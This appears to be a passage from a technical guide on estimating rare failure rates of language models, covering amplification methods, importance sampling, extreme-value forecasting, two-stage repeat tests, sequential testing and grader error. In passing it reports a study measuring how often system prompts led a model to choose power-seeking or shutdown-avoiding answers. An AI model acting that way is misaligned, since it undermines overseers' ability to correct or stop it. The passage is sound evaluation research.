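The overlooked fraction is also a problem in real models, as Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The fine-tuned model used a plain equality test, which is insecure, so rarely that 2,000 attempts typically contained no failures.

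ALE makes the failure common again by reversing the effect of the fine-tuning. If p_M is a token's probability before fine-tuning and p_N its probability afterward, the altered model uses

log p = log p_M + α × (log p_M − log p_N) + constant

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the original. Higher values move the model further in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning. ALE measures how much the output changes as α increases, which requires no grading. This measurement is used to choose a value at which failures are common but haven't yet levelled off. In the token task, the value was 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 attempts failed.

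ALE then extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line:

target rate = measured rate × e^(slope × (target α − measured α))

It calculates the slope by averaging how quickly the probability of each sampled failure changes with α. For example, with a slope of 1.5, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would more than halve the estimate, so small errors in the slope matter over this distance.

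Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts in 41 cases, and 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. They also used importance sampling on the same failures. The table shows five of the cases, from longer programming tasks. Coverage is the share of failures in the direct sample whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures. The last two columns show the estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means they agree exactly.

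| Task and training step | Failure rate from direct count | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, step 10 | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 502, step 8 | 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 502, step 9 | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 329, step 7 | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 326, step 6 | 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first case, the altered model failed in different ways from the fine-tuned one, and importance sampling gave a rate about 77 times too low. The upper end of its 95% interval was only 2% of the direct count. In the second, one rare failure with a large weight probably made the estimate 11 times too high, although the direct count included only five failures. Extrapolation was more accurate in both cases because it doesn't need the altered model to produce the same failures. Its estimates were still eight times too low in the third case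 and five times too high in the fourth.

An evaluator can check the coverage only by taking the direct sample that these methods are meant to avoid. Comparing the two estimates is a partial substitute. They differed by a factor of 100 in the first case, which would have been a clear warning, but only by a factor of three in the third, where both were far too low. The results also come from a single model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

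### Reaching much rarer events

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the altered model to produce the rare event. Their method can start without any examples of the event, but it needs a training signal that shows whether the model is getting closer, because a yes-or-no signal gives no guidance until the first failure appears. The training also penalises the altered model for moving too far from the original, and the penalty grows if a few samples start to dominate the weights.

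The method was tested with GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on more than 300 events whose probabilities could be established independently. For events between one in ten million and one in a billion that depended on particular tokens appearing, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting training. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of about 16. Estimates this accurate could distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 100 million. These artificial events were chosen because they are easy to verify, so the results may not carry over to harmful or incorrect answers.

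*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights alone. The evaluator gives each response a score, such as how difficult it is to read, and samples responses with probability proportional to

original probability × e^(strength × score)

If one response in 1,000 has a high score and this formula makes such responses 1,000 times as likely relative to the rest, they will make up about half of the sample. To draw this sample, a program cuts the current response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours high scores. The researchers repeat this with the formula favouring high scores more or less strongly, and combine the results to recover the original probabilities.

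Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. They generated about 400 million tokens with their method and about as many by direct sampling, and their method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. The least readable texts were often a syllable repeated dozens of times. Some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly their full value when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so those estimates are probably reliable only to within a power of ten.

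Because each step changes only part of a response, this method can miss failures that look very different from the responses it has already found. When Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none of those rarer than about one in 100,000. (They were comparing it with a method of their own.)

Another approach is to divide a severe failure into levels and multiply the probabilities of moving from each level to the next. Suppose 10% of prompts produce more than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those produce more than 3,000, and 30% of those produce more than 8,000. The probability of more than 8,000 tokens is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. To find prompts for each new level, the evaluator makes small changes to prompts that reached the previous level and keeps the changed prompts that still reach that previous level.

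Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RareTrap, needs only prompts and responses, so it works with commercial models. They tested ten open models for extremely long or repetitive responses, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long ones, in some cases with as few as 200 queries. But RareTrap uses a mathematical formula to build prompts from another model's vocabulary, so they don't read like what real users write. The researchers warn that the results do not estimate how common these responses are in deployment.

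Multiplying levels can also work for the single-token problem that Wu and Hilton studied. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies it there and criticises how earlier work compared methods. The usual error measures use the logarithm or the reciprocal of the estimate, so they are undefined when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates to avoid this, but the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which an evaluator doesn't have in practice. Direct sampling usually gives an estimate of zero for a very rare event, so a fair comparison needs a measure that is defined at zero.

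### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Even accurate failure rates for 1,000 questions don't show what will happen on the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, address this with extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. They estimate the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score:

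score = −ln(−ln p)

This method fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one, then extends the line to the number of queries expected in deployment. Unlike the beta-binomial model, which describes all the questions, it uses only the most dangerous ones.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The factor is then two-thirds, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^(−2.67). The last column shows how much the forecast changes if the value for 1,000 queries is 10^(−4.5) instead.

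| Queries | Highest failure probability | With a lower value at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 0.3% |

A threefold difference in one measurement changes the forecast nearly sixfold. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation.

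They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the results of 10,000 or more. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a keyword within it. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

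| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen failure probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest failure probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is. The extreme-value method gave such forecasts 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the other method.

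The forecasts were much more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, when the researchers sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. But they took only 100 responses per query, or 500 for some substances, so this test could not measure very small probabilities. They also forecast how often different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error for the highest probability was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation had made the unwanted answer more likely than not.

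All these forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation. That may be reasonable if the evaluator samples recent traffic and users' behaviour doesn't change. It won't hold if attackers adapt to the model or people start using it for something new. The forecasts also assume that the straight line continues, which the researchers checked only up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation.

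Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with a simpler version of this idea. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest failure probability among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random. If so, nearly every request had versions in both groups, and the test would show that the method can predict failures on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting failures on new requests.

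### Choosing between the methods

The choice of estimation method depends first on how much access the evaluator has to the model, and then on whether the failures come from unusual inputs or from unlikely responses to ordinary ones.

| Method | What it needs | Failures tested | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Questions with parts that can vary, an answer key, some initial failures | Wrong answers to maths problems | Misses difficult inputs, saves little if failures are spread out |
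| Angell and colleagues | Model weights, examples of the behaviour, a judge | Harmful, sycophantic and made-up responses | Unsafe version doesn't produce the original model's failures |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Insecure code | Failure rate doesn't follow a straight line |
| Yang, Mittal and colleagues | Model weights and a training signal | Artificial events with known probabilities | A few samples dominate the weights |
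| Dorman and colleagues | Control over how a response continues, a graded score | Hard-to-read and unusual text | Never reaches isolated failures |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts, responses and a graded score | Very long or repetitive responses | Prompts differ from real use |
| Jones and colleagues | A failure probability for each query | Harmful instructions, unwanted choices | Queries change after the evaluation |

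For a commercial model that provides only text, an evaluator could use the methods of Kim and colleagues or Eshra and colleagues, or forecast from repeated responses, as Jones and colleagues did in their test on Haiku. Kim and colleagues' method is the most practical for questions with right and wrong answers, because wrong answers have no natural scale of severity that a program could use to approach them in steps.

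Evaluators should first test whichever method they choose on a failure common enough to count directly. They should also set aside part of the budget for ordinary random sampling, which doesn't depend on guessing where the failures are. If random sampling finds several failures when the estimate implies almost none, the method has probably missed a region where failures occur.

### From wrong answers to overconfident ones

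The tests of these methods covered wrong or unwanted outputs, or artificial events, and did not measure whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Dorman and colleagues studied the probability that a model assigns to its own text, which is different from the probability that the text is true. Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring calibration, because they collected repeated answers, whose agreement can serve as confidence. A wrong answer given 15 times out of 16 would then be a failure at 94% confidence, but they count it the same as a wrong answer that wins by a single vote.

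An evaluator could adapt the methods by counting only the wrong answers that come with high confidence. For answers with at least 99.9% confidence, the error rate is

error rate = P(wrong and confidence at least 99.9%) ÷ P(confidence at least 99.9%)

The error rate among answers given with at least 99.9% confidence is the share of all answers that are both wrong and this confident, divided by the share that are this confident. Only the first share is rare. If a model is this confident on 80% of questions, a few hundred ordinary queries are enough to estimate the second. If importance sampling then estimates the first at 0.2%, the error rate is 0.002 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25%, which is at least two and a half times what the stated confidence allows.

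Changing the inputs is probably a safer way to make rare failures more frequent than changing the model, because it leaves the model and the way it states its confidence unchanged. An unsafe or retrained version might make the same mistake but express more doubt about it. Importance sampling can correct for that only if the altered model sometimes makes the mistake with high confidence, so the evaluator would have to check that the sample includes such answers.

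## Sizing an evaluation step by step

An evaluator looking for rare overconfident failures has to settle most of the design before the main test begins:

1. Define the failure by a confidence threshold and a tolerated error rate. For the made-up model, these are 95% and 5%.
2. State the smallest share of questions that matters. Here it is 1%.
3. Run a pilot to estimate how much results vary between questions and between repeats of the same question.
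4. Choose the number of questions (N) and the number of repeats (R).
5. Fix the decision rule, meaning the result that will count as an alarm.
6. Run the test, and confirm every alarm with fresh queries.

The first step also requires choosing a second, higher error rate that the test must detect. Telling a 6% error rate from a 5% one on a single question takes about 4,000 repeats, so in practice this second rate has to be much higher than the tolerated rate. The made-up model gets its affected questions wrong 95% of the time.

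The share in the second step depends on how much harm a failure would do, and it largely determines the cost:

N ≈ 3 ÷ (share × chance that an affected question triggers the alarm)

This is the rule of three, adjusted for affected questions that the test misses. If the share refers to answers above the confidence threshold, only those answers count towards N. If a model states 95% confidence or more on only half of the questions, the evaluation needs twice as many questions.

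### What a pilot can show

If 1% of questions are affected, a pilot of 50 questions has a 39% chance of including one. The pilot therefore can't measure the rare failure, but it does show how often the model states high confidence and whether its ordinary mistakes recur when the evaluator repeats a question. Two or three runs per question are enough for the variance formulas given earlier. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, instead fits a statistical model that separates the sources of variation and estimates each question's difficulty.

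No single number of repeats suits every test. Ku and Siddiqui derive the number from a target for precision or power. An early draft of their protocol treated 30 as an adequate minimum for every test, but they dropped this after checking how wide the resulting intervals were.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose a sample size from data, in this case the number of rewordings of a test needed for a stable average score. A rewording can change the instructions, answer labels, spacing or examples in the prompt, but not the meaning. The evaluator first sets an acceptable error and a risk of exceeding it, with suggested values of one percentage point and 10%. A reference model then takes the test in 100 rewordings, and the evaluator treats its average over all 100 as the true score. For each smaller number n, a program draws many sets of n rewordings and records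 how far each set's average is from the full average.

The recipe is to use the smallest n at which 95% of the sets are within one point, which is slightly stricter than the 10% risk requires. The variance of the scores must pass the same check. For example, if the standard deviation of scores across rewordings is 2 points, the average needs about 16 rewordings, because 1.96 × 2 ÷ √16 is just under one point.

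The required number differed between models and between question sets. The number for Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so evaluators can sometimes run the compute-intensive first step on a smaller model. Lior and colleagues did not study how the number depends on the size of the question set, and they made only a preliminary comparison of temperature settings.

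A tolerance of one point is too loose for rare failures, since the made-up model's fault lowers its average accuracy by only 0.9 points. The evaluator can instead use the same resampling to test the planned alarm, by drawing many sets of N questions and R repeats from the pilot data, adding simulated questions that fail at the chosen rate, and counting how often the alarm goes off.

### Testing in two stages

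The three-repeat design uses most of its queries to repeat questions that the model has already answered correctly. A two-stage design avoids this. The evaluator asks roughly 320 different questions once each, then asks every wrongly answered question five more times. The alarm goes off if the model gets at most one of the five repeats right on any question.

An affected question triggers the alarm if the model gets it wrong the first time and then gets at least four of the five repeats wrong:

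0.95 × (0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴) = 0.93

For an ordinary question, the chance is about 1.5 in a million. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3 ÷ (0.01 × 0.93) questions, or 322 by the exact formula. The model gets about 19 of them wrong the first time, which adds 95 repeats, so the test takes about 420 queries on average.

The table compares designs with a 95% chance of detecting the fault. The last column is for a model that has a 5% chance of failing on each question.

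| Design | Questions | Queries | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, each question once | 7,000 | 7,000 | 4% |
| Every question three times, alarm if all are wrong | 350 | 1,050 | 4% |
| Wrong answers repeated twice, alarm if both are wrong | 343 | 384 | 4% |
| Wrong answers repeated five times, alarm at one correct or none | 322 | 417 | 0.05% |

Using two follow-up repeats instead of five would save about 30 queries, but five make false alarms more than 80 times rarer. If a new question costs as much as 20 answers, the two-stage test saves only about 15% compared with the three-repeat test, because both need over 300 questions.

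If one question in a thousand is affected, the two-stage design needs about 3,200 questions and 4,000 queries. The test of average accuracy needs about 460,000 queries and is still less likely to detect the miscalibration.

### What the two-stage test misses

The test works best when the model nearly always gets the affected questions wrong. The table shows what happens when 1% of questions are affected but the failures are milder. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the share of such questions if a test of 322 questions produces no alarms.

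| Failure probability on affected questions | Chance that an affected question triggers the alarm | Chance of detection | Upper bound on their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 59% | 85% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 9% | 26% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% | None |

The test almost never detects a 20% failure probability, even though that is four times the 5% that 95% confidence allows. For failures that occur half the time, the evaluator can raise the alarm at two or fewer correct answers out of five, instead of one or fewer. This increases the chance of detection from 26% to 56% with the same number of queries, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm to about 2%.

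Occasional failures need a different follow-up, because most of them occur on questions that the model got right the first time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two models 5,694 requests from AIR-BENCH five times each and then 150 times each in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses with 5 queries per request | 7.50% | 0.63% |
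| Unsafe responses with 150 queries per request | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Requests with no failures in 5 queries | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of these that failed in the run of 150 | 16.0% | 3.8% |

The average failure rate hardly changed, but hundreds of requests that had looked safe produced at least one unsafe response. To find them with fewer queries, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-query results to predict which requests were likely to fail, based on their wording and meaning. The 10% of clean requests it ranked most likely to fail contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. A much simpler method, which counted failures among the 20 most similar requests, found 23% and 18%.

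As in the study by Angell and colleagues, some of these failures may be grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, 14% of safe requests would appear to fail. Gemma's 3.8% shows that the grader's false-flag rate was lower than that on Gemma's responses, but Qwen's result is less certain. One of the researchers checked 200 responses and found that 81% of those the grader had flagged were real failures, and that the grader had caught 76% of the failures.

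Like the three-repeat test, the two-stage test can raise more alarms than the comparison table suggests, because real models often repeat their mistakes. Suppose a model has an average failure rate of 5% and its failure probabilities follow the concentrated beta pattern that Wang found (a = 0.05, b = 0.95). About 1.8% of questions would then trigger the alarm, or six in a test of 322, so a decision rule that acts on any alarm would be useless. If a pilot shows recurring mistakes, that is a reason to set a limit on the share of questions that trigger the alarm instead. Six alarms in 322 questions give a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4% for that share.

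### Why stopping early causes errors

Evaluators often watch the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. This can invalidate ordinary confidence intervals, which are calculated as if the number of queries didn't depend on the results.

Suppose an evaluator stops at the first failure and reports one failure in n queries. If the true failure rate is 1%, the reported rate averages 4.7%, because early failures produce very high estimates. With a true rate of 0.1%, the 95% Wilson interval contains it only 84% of the time. (The exact binomial interval happens to remain valid under this particular stopping rule.)

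Even the exact bound fails if the evaluator stops when the results look clean. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator can allow no failures in 299 queries, one in 473, two in 628 or three in 773. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass each of these tests at most 5% of the time. But if the evaluator starts with 299 queries and adds enough for the next test whenever there are too many failures, the same model would pass one of the four tests 11% of the time.

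The evaluator can sometimes stop early without changing the result. In the second stage of the two-stage test, a question can no longer trigger the alarm once the model has answered it correctly twice, so the evaluator can skip the remaining repeats. The evaluator can also stop after four wrong answers, since the alarm is then certain. Together these shortcuts reduce the average test from about 420 queries to about 370.

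### Sequential tests and confidence sequences

A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after every query. One kind works like a bet against a hypothesis, such as "the failure rate is at least 1%". The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and chooses an alternative, such as a rate of 0.1%. After each query, the evaluator multiplies the score by the probability of the result under the alternative, divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. A correct answer multiplies the score by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1.

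If the hypothesis is true, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 20, however often they have checked it. The table shows what the evaluator gives up in exchange for checking as often as they like.

| Failures so far | Queries needed if the number is fixed in advance | Queries needed in the sequential test |
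|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

To use the middle column, the evaluator has to pick one row before starting, whereas with the last column they can start at the first row and move to the next after a failure.

*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) uses this method to study how systems of language models handle words such as "this" or "here", whose meaning depends on context. Its example tests a success rate of 50% against an alternative of 70%, so each success multiplies the score by 1.4 and each failure by 0.6. After 14 successes in 20 trials, the score is 1.4¹⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 5.2. This is below 20, so the result is undecided, and the researchers can add trials without raising the false-alarm rate. If 70% of trials continued to succeed, the score would reach 20 after about 37 trials.

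A confidence sequence extends the same idea to intervals. It gives a new interval after every query, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build one by running a sequential test on every possible score and keeping the scores not yet rejected. They also let the evaluator choose the most informative questions as the test proceeds, although choosing questions at random did better on some datasets.

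The choice of formula matters a great deal for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a general-purpose confidence sequence to the failure rate on one prompt. After n queries, the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

√(ln(2 × log₂(2n) ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n)

If no failures occur, the upper end of this interval falls below 1% after about 32,000 queries, compared with 332 for the betting test. The formula requires so many queries because it allows for the large random variation of a failure rate near 50%, while the betting test accounts for the much smaller variation of a rate near zero.

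Methods that stop early to save money are usually designed for average scores. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks the results after each batch of questions, using a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated checks. Across 206 models that handle images and text, stopping at a margin of error of 2.5 points saved 80% of the computation. That is a good trade-off for ranking models, but a margin that wide would completely hide the made-up model's fault.

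*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes its stopping rule about five times stricter when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a test may otherwise stop before any rare events appear. A model that fails 1% of the time has a success rate of 99%, so the stricter rule would not apply unless the evaluator counted failures as successes.

### False alarms over many questions

Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are affected, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects nine of them. It also flags about 50 of the other 990, so about 85% of the alarms are false. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over many evaluations.

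In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied systems in which one model searches for patterns in another's behaviour. When they checked the reported patterns, they found false discovery rates between 40% and 95%.

Their first remedy is to spend half of the query budget on the search and the other half on new queries that test the reported patterns, then accept only the patterns with strong enough evidence. This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer real patterns on average for the same budget. A second method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss by adjusting the required evidence to the number of patterns tested, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess this number in advance.

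The two-stage test also separates the search from the test. Its first stage selects about 19 questions, and only the five new answers to each count towards the alarm. The evaluator therefore has to correct for 19 tests rather than 322. The usual method, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, starts with a p-value for each question, which is the probability of doing at least this badly if the failure rate were 5%. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

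p-value ≤ rank × 0.10 ÷ 19

All questions up to that rank count as discoveries. A question with three wrong answers out of five has a p-value of 0.0012, below the first-rank limit of 0.0053, so it always counts. A question with two wrong answers has a p-value of 0.023, so it counts only if at least five questions have two or more wrong answers.

The evaluator should also collect new answers before reporting how often a flagged question fails. A question that fails half the time is flagged only if at least four of its original five answers fail, so the failure rate estimated from those answers would be 80% or more. Twenty new answers would give an unbiased estimate, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

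### When the grader makes mistakes

Even a good grader produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. For example, if 0.1% of 100,000 answers are wrong, a grader that catches 95% of wrong answers but also flags 0.5% of right ones would flag about 95 wrong answers and 500 right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the grader | 95 | 500 |

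Only 95 of the 595 flagged answers are wrong, so 16% of the grader's flags are correct. Many graders are less accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. It identified 87% of the similar pairs but also labeled 3% of the others as similar. With those error rates, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct at a failure rate of 0.1%.

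Regrading the flagged answers helps a great deal if the second grader's mistakes are independent of the first's. A second grader with the same error rates would again flag 90 of the 95 wrong answers but only two or three of the 500 right ones, so 97% of the remaining flags would be correct. If it repeated half of the first grader's false alarms, only 27% would be correct. Two language models may well make the same mistake on the same answer, so having a person read all 595 is safer.

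In the two-stage test, a grader's random mistakes rarely matter because they seldom recur on the same question. Incorrect reference answers matter more. If 1% of them were wrong, a test of 322 questions would wrongly flag about three, about as many as it would correctly flag. Checking the reference answers for the six or so flagged questions takes little time.

An evaluator can also correct the overall failure rate without checking individual answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard formula:

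true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (0.595% − 0.5%) ÷ (95% − 0.5%), or 0.1%, which matches the true failure rate. But the evaluator has to know the grader's error rates. If they estimated the false-flag rate from 2,000 right answers that a person had checked, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 points would take about 55,000 checked answers. For rare failures, reading the 595 flagged answers is much less work and gives a better estimate.

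The correction is more useful when failures are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. It recommends a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers to decide how to divide the remaining human checks between the two kinds. Its formula implies that when failures are rare, almost all of the checks should go to right answers. But ten right answers are too few to estimate a false-flag rate of 0.5%, so the pilot would need to be much larger.

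A grader's error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scores a grader by adding the share of right answers it accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects, then subtracting one. A perfect grader scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. In one biology comparison, using the same correction for grader error on both models reversed the sign of the difference between them. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's score separately for each model.

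If the grader flags nothing, the correction can't help. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that the true failure rate could then be anything, unless a person has checked how many failures the grader catches. One way to check is to give the grader answers known to be wrong. If it catches 59 out of 59, its catch rate for failures of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises only from 3 ÷ n to about 3.2 ÷ n.

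### What to report

Evaluators don't yet have a settled standard for reporting such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover how to interpret results.

At a minimum, a report should state N and R separately, because "1,000 queries" could mean 1,000 questions asked once or ten questions asked 100 times each. It should give the model version, the temperature, the reasoning mode and the exact wording of the request for confidence. It should also state the decision rule, when the evaluator chose it, how many questions or patterns they tested, and the grader's measured error rates.

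A result with no alarms needs an upper bound, together with the kind of failure to which the bound applies. For the two-stage test, a suitable statement would be:

We drew 322 questions at random from those customers asked last month and put each to the model once. The model stated at least 95% confidence in every answer. We repeated each question it got wrong five times, and it answered each correctly at least twice. We can therefore be 95% confident that the model would get no more than 1% of such questions wrong on at least 95% of attempts. The test could not rule out that the model fails half the time on up to 10% of questions.

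The bound applies only to the population from which the questions were sampled. If the evaluator had taken the 322 questions from a public benchmark, the bound would apply to questions like those in the benchmark, which may be easier or cleaner than what customers ask.

A bound also goes out of date when the provider retires the version tested. Ku and Siddiqui examined 22 retired commercial models and found that the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months. In one comparison between a model and its host's recommended replacement, the usual decision changed in 19 of 50 cases. The evaluator should save every response, because it may be impossible to repeat the test on the same model later.
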